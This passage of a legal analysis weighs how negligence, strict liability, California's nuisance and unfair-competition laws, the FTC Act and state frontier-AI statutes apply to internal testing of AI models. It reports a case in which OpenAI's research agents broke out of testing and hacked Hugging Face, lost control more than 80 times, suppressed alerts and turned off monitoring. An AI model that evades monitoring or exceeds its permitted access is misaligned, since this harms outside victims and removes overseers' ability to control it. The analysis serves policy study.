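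Scholars also disagree about whether choosing to do something dangerous can itself be negligent. Weil argues that courts look only for missing precautions, so a company that takes every known precaution escapes liability even if nobody knows how to make the activity safe. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. One of the judges, Lord Reid, said that if a club could not play cricket there without substantial risk, it should not play there at all. By that reasoning, a jury could find a company negligent for running an automated research programme like the one in scenario 3, however good its monitoring, but only after the programme had hurt someone.

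### Published standards and a company's own rules

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, because juries need something concrete to compare a developer's conduct with and published standards can provide it. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. No law requires private developers to follow it, but a court can treat it as evidence of what careful developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally give great weight to a failure to meet industry safety standards. Courts often give even more weight to a breach of a safety statute, which is one way the state laws on frontier AI could matter in private suits.

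Doing what the rest of the industry does is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision, also by Hand, about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. Few tugs then carried a working radio, which would have picked up the weather forecast, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. This matters for AI, where three or four laboratories may set the custom. If all of them isolated their hacking tests equally badly, a court could find all of them negligent.

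A company's own safety framework can also become evidence against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's safety rules. Such rules do not set the legal standard, since an organisation may aim higher than the law requires. But if the developer in scenario 1 had published a framework promising that a person would watch every hacking test, it would have trouble explaining how its agents' intrusion went unnoticed for a week. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to publish vaguer promises, because detailed ones give plaintiffs more to quote.

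### California's AB 316

In California, a developer also cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which Assembly Bill 316 added with effect from January 1, 2026, bars that defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI. The wording does not mention release or sale, so it covers internal models.

The legislature acted before any defendant was known to have won with this defence, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators. The analysis cites a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

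AB 316 is narrow. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the final text allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In scenario 1, the developer cannot blame the agents, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do. With a new kind of model, that argument may give the developer much of the protection that blaming the agents would have. AB 316 also does not change the rule on financial loss, and a New York court using New York law might not apply the statute at all.

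### Product liability without a product on the market

The International Center for Law & Economics also relies on product liability law, which can make a company that sells a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, sometimes even if the company was careful. This law applies much more naturally to a chatbot that harms its user than to an internal model.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, while a California judge had decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not. Product liability also applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed, which is a more serious obstacle for scenario 1. Courts have extended liability to leased goods, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers has not supplied it to anyone.

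Ramakrishnan illustrates the gap with a company that uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent. While chatting with a stranger, the model endorses his delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother could sue the company for negligence but could not recover under product liability.

Selling access to the same model, as OpenAI did with one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, probably makes no difference, because no customer had bought the copies that ran inside the company. The product liability grade for the break-out is therefore "none".

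### Is frontier development abnormally dangerous?

Some activities are so hazardous that a company must pay for the harm they cause even if it took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability, and blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Many courts decide whether an activity qualifies by weighing six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The table applies them to internal tests of highly capable models.

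| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents have already broken into outside computers | Most tests harm nobody |
| Harm likely to be great | Capable agents could attack vital services | Known losses are modest so far |
| Care cannot remove the risk | Safeguards on these models are imperfect | Cutting off the internet would have prevented the known break-ins |
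| Uncommon activity | Only a few companies do it | More companies will soon have similar models |
| Unsuitable place | Networked agents can reach victims anywhere | The factor was meant for physical sites |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Outsiders bear risks they did not choose | Tests of this kind help defenders to find flaws |

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, relies on the Hugging Face break-in to argue for strict liability. Strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months, and would stop companies from passing the cost of accidents to the public. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. This limit is a serious problem for the New York firm, but not for people injured in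 an attack on a water utility.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for frontier AI development. He expects dangerous capabilities to spread, and the newer Restatement (Third) excludes activities in common use from strict liability. He also worries that companies would withhold useful abilities if they had to pay for every misuse. Courts have also generally refused to impose strict liability on those who only sell dangerous things, such as guns.

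The last two objections are about release, so they are much weaker when a developer runs the agents itself. A company running a hacking test is more like someone who blasts with dynamite than someone who sells it. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are very reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Strict liability is therefore arguable if a court treats a digital intrusion as physical harm and agrees that careful isolation cannot remove the risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, that would impose strict liability by statute.

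### The argument that liability prevents harm

Defenders of existing law usually claim that tort law does more than compensate people for harm. They say the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance, even if no official ever inspects them.

Van der Merwe and colleagues, like Dickinson, think courts can adapt to new technology more easily than rule-makers can. They also argue that a company will find it harder to influence judges in fifty states than one regulator, and that it may go beyond official requirements because meeting them does not guarantee that it will win in court. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing will help to defend the company later. He cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation from a lawsuit can deter it more than the payment. Yet all these writers think liability should support regulation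 rather than replace it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants to rely on tort law much more. He thinks the basic problem is that developers gain from building powerful systems while everyone else bears much of the risk. Ordinary damages can correct this incentive for harms that a company can pay for. For a catastrophe too large to compensate, he proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim's actual loss. Courts would impose them after a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

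His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, though the catastrophe never happened. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. The company must pay that amount as well, so each participant receives a further $20 million.

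The calculation assumes that every such gamble ends in an award. If only one in ten led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty and have to make their estimates earlier, with less evidence.

Present law is a bigger obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, and the US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the actual loss would be constitutional. In scenario 1, nine times $400,000 is $3.6 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Weil's example needs a ratio of 200 to 1. He has some precedent, since in 1993 the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme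 could have done much greater harm.

Weil thinks state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages on their own authority. In California they probably could not, because a statute limits those damages to cases of oppression, fraud or malice. His proposal is best understood as a reform. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he describes the present system as not set up to handle catastrophic risk from AI.

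### No injury, hidden proof and slow courts

Negligence law gives no claim to a person who was endangered but not harmed. Nobody outside the company suffers a loss in scenarios 2, 3 and 4, so all three get a grade of "none" for compensation. A company could still be careful in these scenarios because it fears a later accident, but that depends on its own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies moving fastest may be those that most underestimate their risks.

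Weil admits that his scheme works badly unless small accidents come before large ones. Self-improvement may be such a case, since a research programme could run smoothly for months and then produce a system nobody can control. He also concedes that liability cannot deal with competitive pressure. If one company's rapid progress pushes a rival to cut corners, and the rival's model then hurts people, the victims have no realistic claim against the first company.

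Scenario 5 is more promising for a plaintiff. If someone steals the weights and uses them to attack a hospital, an injured patient can argue that the developer should have guarded the weights better. Courts often hesitate to make one party pay for another's crime, but less so when a dangerous thing was poorly secured and the crime was foreseeable. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax owed the public a duty to guard against theft. The patient therefore has an arguable claim for compensation, and it is much stronger if a security review had identified the weakness six months earlier.

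A victim also has to discover the harm and who caused it, which at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not done. Once a lawsuit is under way, the plaintiff can demand internal documents, which is one of tort law's strengths. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, for example, his estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week.

But the same power gives companies a reason not to create the documents. The written report to the chief executive in scenario 4 would be valuable evidence for anyone the model later harmed, and it could support punitive damages. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer that its testers not look for risks at all. Ramakrishnan considers this especially dangerous in AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks, and he concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse".

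Even a strong claim takes years to resolve, and most cases settle without producing a precedent. The research in scenario 3 takes three months. The systems involved would be several generations old by the time an appeals court explained what careful automated research requires.

### Losses beyond the company's worth

A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of liability stops growing once the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Suppose an experiment has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but if the company is worth $1 trillion, its expected payment is at most $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $3 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

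Ramakrishnan gives figures for a smaller company, worth $5 billion, whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The company can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of harm | Expected harm to everyone | Most the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
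| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the company's total cost is lowest with the basic one, at $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a company that takes enough care may owe nothing. This holds if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable. The company would then pay $50 million and avoid liability, which is less than the basic programme's total cost of $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million cost. A purely self-interested company would choose the basic programme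 and risk bankruptcy.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and Weil would require more of it as models become more capable. However, no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. The best-known American precedent, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe after an accident. This helps victims receive some money quickly, but leaves them or the public to bear any loss above the cap.

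### Could anyone stop the research first?

A plaintiff who wants a federal court to issue an injunction before harm occurs needs standing, which requires a personal injury that has happened or is about to happen. The Supreme Court has said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", or that there must at least be a substantial risk it will occur. To get a preliminary injunction, which a court issues before deciding the case, the plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. State courts have their own standing rules, some of them looser, but a judge would still want evidence of a real threat to the plaintiff.

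Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii because they thought it might destroy the Earth. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. A person who sued to stop the research in scenario 3 would probably lack standing too. They could cite far more expert support for their fears, but they still could not point to an incident or explain why the danger threatened them in particular.

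In 1984, a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying modified bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. An appeals court upheld the order the next year. But the challengers relied on a statute that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project, and the NIH had approved this one. If a private AI company needs no federal approval for its research, opponents have no comparable decision to challenge.

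The New York firm would have a better chance after the break-out, because it has already suffered an intrusion. It would have to show that another intrusion was likely, perhaps by proving the developer had resumed its tests without fixing the containment. A judge who agreed would probably order better isolation and let the rest of the research continue. In scenario 4 the natural plaintiff is the water utility, but in version A it knows nothing, and in version B the company has told it that the model is safe. Even if an employee leaked the test results, the utility could not identify anyone planning an attack.

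In scenario 1, a plaintiff could therefore argue for an order to stop, but only to prevent a repetition. In scenario 3, no private person has a plausible claim to such an order. States have a stronger claim because they can sue over a public nuisance without having suffered a loss themselves.

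## Consumer protection, public nuisance and the California case

California sued OpenAI over an alleged public nuisance on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first brought by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The case is also the most direct test so far of the claim that existing law covers internal testing, because both laws behind it are older than AI. California enacted its nuisance statute in 1872, and its Unfair Competition Law originated in 1933. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, summarised the legal rule as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place", which somewhat simplifies both laws.

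### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta mainly argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete a task, yet removed the safeguards that customers' versions have and tested the models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

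Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public when it said that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies at the time and continuing despite evidence that its security was inadequate. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The case therefore includes facts like those of scenario 2.

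OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint's introduction mentions recursive self-improvement as one reason developers need adequate safeguards. But the two legal claims concern unsafe testing and misleading statements, not automated research as such.

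### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the state has to prove only one of the three. Courts interpret "business practice" broadly. The phrase does not require a sale, so a company's internal tests can probably qualify.

The Unfair Competition Law treats a practice as unlawful if it violates some other law, in effect borrowing that law and adding its own penalties. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a nuisance. It cites no AI or computer crime statute. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, which resembles an offence under California's computer crime law. But if the state borrowed that offence, it would have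 to prove the mental state the offence requires, which is the same difficulty a prosecution would face. Borrowing the nuisance statute would avoid this problem and let the state collect penalties for a nuisance, which a nuisance claim alone does not provide.

"Unfair" has no settled definition in cases about harm to the public. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, some ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has already adopted, and some apply the federal test described below. Unfairness is the most promising of the three grounds for challenging internal testing, because the state does not need to show a customer, a false statement or an intention to break in. It is also the hardest to predict. A judge may decline to settle a complex policy question under such a general term, and OpenAI could argue that the legislature addressed that question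 in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. The best precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which arose after Nike defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law could apply, because a company that makes factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales is engaging in commercial speech. The case settled, so no court decided whether Nike's claims were false. A safety promise about a laboratory is much like a promise about a factory, since customers don't see either place but may care what happens there.

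California's attorney general can bring such a case without showing that the state lost anything. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, a condition voters added in 2004 that may matter in a separate suit by four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), published four days before Bonta sued, is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits argue more broadly than the state, saying the companies "must be stopped" because they cannot reliably control their systems. They also warn of a runaway process once AI improves itself without human intervention. The nonprofits may be able to show a loss, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to a threat.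 Even then, they would have to prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air. Under California's statute, it must affect a community or "any considerable number of persons", though it need not affect them all equally. A company can create one without intending to. The table below applies these elements to OpenAI's testing.

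| Element | The state's case | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A right the public shares | Anyone who relies on the internet is at risk | The agents entered private servers, not a public place |
| A considerable number of people | Businesses, public institutions and internet users are exposed | The people who suffered a known loss are far fewer |
| Substantial interference | Hundreds of agents attacked for about two and a half days | The known harm was limited |
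| Unreasonable interference | The potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing | Hacking tests also help defenders |
| OpenAI caused it | OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers | Little |

The state has a good answer to the doubt about unreasonableness. A court would weigh the value of testing unsafely rather than the value of testing in general, and OpenAI could keep most of the benefits of its hacking tests by isolating them properly.

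The state's case is unusually strong on causation. Companies facing nuisance suits have often argued that they merely sold a product and that other people did the damage. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. California's courts have been more receptive to such suits, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. OpenAI never handed control of its research model to a buyer, so the lack of a product on the market, which defeats a product liability claim, helps the state's nuisance claim.

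The state's greatest difficulty is that it wants to prevent future harm. Courts have sometimes treated carelessly stored gunpowder as a public nuisance before it exploded, but the danger of gunpowder was well known. Bonta has to show that OpenAI still poses a danger even though the company says it has strengthened its security, and the incidents after July are important evidence for this.

In scenario 1, these laws arguably forbid the company's conduct, but a court would have to accept that careless internal testing is an unfair practice or that a danger spread across the internet interferes with a public right. The state's case in scenario 3 is much weaker because no agent has entered anyone's computer. The state would have to persuade a judge, almost entirely with forecasts, that the research itself threatens the public.

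### What the state could win

The state wants an injunction that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, says in Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the case could also produce a fuller account of the incident through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent this. The state needs more information. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, but OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

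An injunction could guard against the next break-out, but it would come too late for the first victim. Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face attack. He could have asked for a preliminary injunction sooner, and California judges grant those more readily to public officials enforcing a statute than to private plaintiffs. But no official knew about the attack while it was happening, and neither law requires a company to report an incident.

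The state also seeks to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation, with a separate penalty for each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
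| Each hacking action in that attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

The statute does not define what counts as one violation, and courts have counted violations differently. When the online retailer Overstock advertised misleading discounts, a court counted each day as a violation and imposed $6.8 million in penalties. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court counted each deceptive marketing communication as a violation and upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. Counting every hacking action as a violation would be aggressive, because one decision to run a test led to thousands of them.

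The misleading statements could cost more than the break-ins. If a court found that OpenAI had deceived a million Californians and counted each person as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for one defendant would be $2.5 billion. A judge would probably impose far less, since the court must consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. At the other extreme, a $200,000 penalty would be too small to deter anyone, at half of what the New York firm spent in scenario 1.

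These penalties go to the government, so the victim of a break-out would receive none of them. The Unfair Competition Law allows courts to return money that a company took from someone, but not to award damages, and OpenAI did not take the money that Hugging Face spent on repairs. Compensation under that law is therefore "none" in scenario 1. California also lets anyone who suffers a special injury sue for public nuisance, so Hugging Face could bring its own claim, which is arguable.

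### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that California was targeting one company for a problem all the leading laboratories have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. Myrow reports that he also said the company had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

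The point about other laboratories is a weak legal defence, because a practice can be unfair even if every competitor does it, and a danger that several companies create may be a greater nuisance than one company's. It has more merit as a complaint about selective enforcement, although TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic. OpenAI's stronger safeguards matter more, because a judge who believes they work has less reason to order new ones.

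No ruling in the case appears to be public as of early December 2026. A state's lawyers consider the argument serious enough to take to court, which is enough to grade it as arguable. An early ruling that allowed the claims to proceed would strengthen the argument but would not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The federal counterpart of these state laws is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, about something that would affect their choices. For unfairness, Congress wrote a test with three parts, all of which the FTC must prove:

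1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC has long used this power against companies with poor computer security. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, citing Bloomberg, says these cases have produced billions of dollars in settlements. The cases usually concern businesses that lost their own customers' data, whereas in the break-out of scenario 1, the developer's agents copied data that people had entrusted to a different company.

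That difference does not necessarily rule out an FTC claim. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a website acted unfairly by letting users create cheques without adequately checking who owned the bank account. Fraudsters had used the site to take money from strangers who had never dealt with it. If the agents in scenario 1 expose the personal data of the New York firm's users, the FTC has an arguable case, because those users could not have avoided the exposure. The case is harder to make if the agents copied only the firm's source code, because the FTC would then have to treat the firm as an injured consumer.

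Scenarios 2 and 3 have no obvious consumer. Nobody buys the internal agents' work or gives them data, and no injury follows. The FTC could argue that injury is "likely", but it would need evidence of a specific danger to consumers. This is why public promises matter so much to the agency's power over internal use. If a company tells customers that it monitors every agent, its monitoring becomes a consumer matter, at least if the promise helps to sell its products.

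An FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into AI companies in September, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The following month, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards and what the companies tell users about privacy, and requested marketing material. The request for marketing material suggests that the agency is considering deception as well as unfairness.

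The investigation may take years and end without a case. Even if the FTC wins, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can order the company to stop, and fine it if it disobeys. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to test AI agents safely would face the same objection unless it specified the precautions.

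### A false statement and a silence

Consumer protection law treats the two versions of scenario 4 very differently.

In version B, the company publishes a statement that its testing has found the model safe. It could argue that "safe" is only an opinion, but the statement describes test results, and those results showed the opposite. If the company wanted to reassure customers of its other products, California law clearly forbids the statement, because the statute prohibits fraudulent practices and *Kasky* extends it to factual claims about a company's own operations. Whether federal law forbids it is arguable, because the FTC would have to show that a claim about an unreleased model affects consumers' choices.

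In version A, the company says nothing, and silence alone is rarely deceptive. In 1984 the FTC considered a tractor maker that had not properly warned buyers that fuel could spurt out of the tank. It found the silence unfair but not deceptive, and even the unfairness finding depended on people who owned and used the tractors. The water utility in scenario 4 has bought nothing from the developer. The grade for version A is therefore "none", unless the silence makes something the company has said misleading. An earlier promise to announce any dangerous capability could change the grade. So could selling access to the model, because a seller may have a duty to disclose a serious safety hazard to its customers.

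A state could still argue that running such a model without adequate security is a nuisance, but that argument is about the company's precautions and would be the same in both versions.

Even in version B, a court order to correct the statement and pay penalties would not by itself stop staff from using the model. An official would probably not learn that the statement was false unless an employee revealed the testers' written report. As with negligence, the law also gives the company a reason to publish less about safety.

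### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI has accepted some safety duties that its competitors have not. In 2025 it wanted to restructure so that its business could raise money more easily. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* explains that the plan was subject to review by the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They had this power because they supervise charities, not because OpenAI develops AI.

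Bonta used it to negotiate with OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says he secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, says the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

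The agreement imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, which neither the Unfair Competition Law nor nuisance law does. Its phrase "each model" could include one that OpenAI never plans to release, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI failed to hold a required review, California could sue over the broken agreement without proving harm. But a review by the company's own committee is a modest precaution, and the power to block a release would not necessarily let the committee halt the model's internal use. Whether the agreement obliges OpenAI to contain its tests therefore depends on how broadly a court reads the agreement's security commitments. Bonta did not cite the agreement on the title page of his complaint, and he may have preferred claims that he could also bring against other developers.

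Some critics think the agreement requires too little. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged Bonta in May to revisit it. They were mainly concerned about the nonprofit's mission and its billions of dollars in charitable assets, not the containment of agents.

The agreement does not affect the five scenarios, because the imaginary company never made such an agreement. Anthropic and Google did not need a charity regulator's consent to restructure. California obtained these duties because of how OpenAI's founders happened to organise it in 2015, so the same method is unlikely to work across the industry.

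### Fifteen states and the Florida suit

Other states responded to the Hugging Face attack before California's court case, but with less force. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Forkast reports that the demand covered pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warned of sanctions if OpenAI failed to keep the evidence. Such a letter is not a court order, but it makes it very difficult for a company to claim later that it deleted records without expecting a lawsuit, and courts can punish a party for destroying evidence when it expected one. This protection is useful for internal incidents because almost all the evidence belongs to the company.

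The states also called on OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct. The states made these requests in a letter, which OpenAI had no legal duty to obey. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws, but describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released". OpenAI had not released it, so a legal theory that required a release would fail.

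Florida, one of the 15, had already sued OpenAI on June 1, five weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-defendant. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, also over the chatbot and its users.

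Florida may find it difficult to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but it can easily show that ChatGPT has consumers in the state. Millions of Floridians use ChatGPT, they saw OpenAI's advertisements, and some of them paid for subscriptions. Those users also give Florida's courts authority over a company based in California. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT inside its San Francisco offices, Florida would have had no customers to protect and probably no basis for suing in its own courts. A victory for Florida would therefore confirm that existing consumer law works for chatbots, but it would do little to answer the question in California's case.

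## State laws written for frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for the companies that train the most capable models. These laws impose duties even when there is no customer or injured person, and all three mention internal use. Only California's was in force in December 2026, so the grades here depend on it alone. New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

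### Whom the laws bind

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures.

*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in its archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes the original training and later modifications, so a version that engineers adapt for research and never release still qualifies. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

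Most of the duties bind only large developers, and the revenue threshold can miss companies that use their models only internally. A company could raise billions from investors and still fall below the threshold because it keeps its models to itself and sells nothing. It would still have to report serious incidents, but SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine it under that law for failing to report.

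New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's thresholds and most of its wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, does the same. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) gives New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in Illinois.

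| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but published frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
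| Must developers register? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three states' laws amount to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and everywhere else. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

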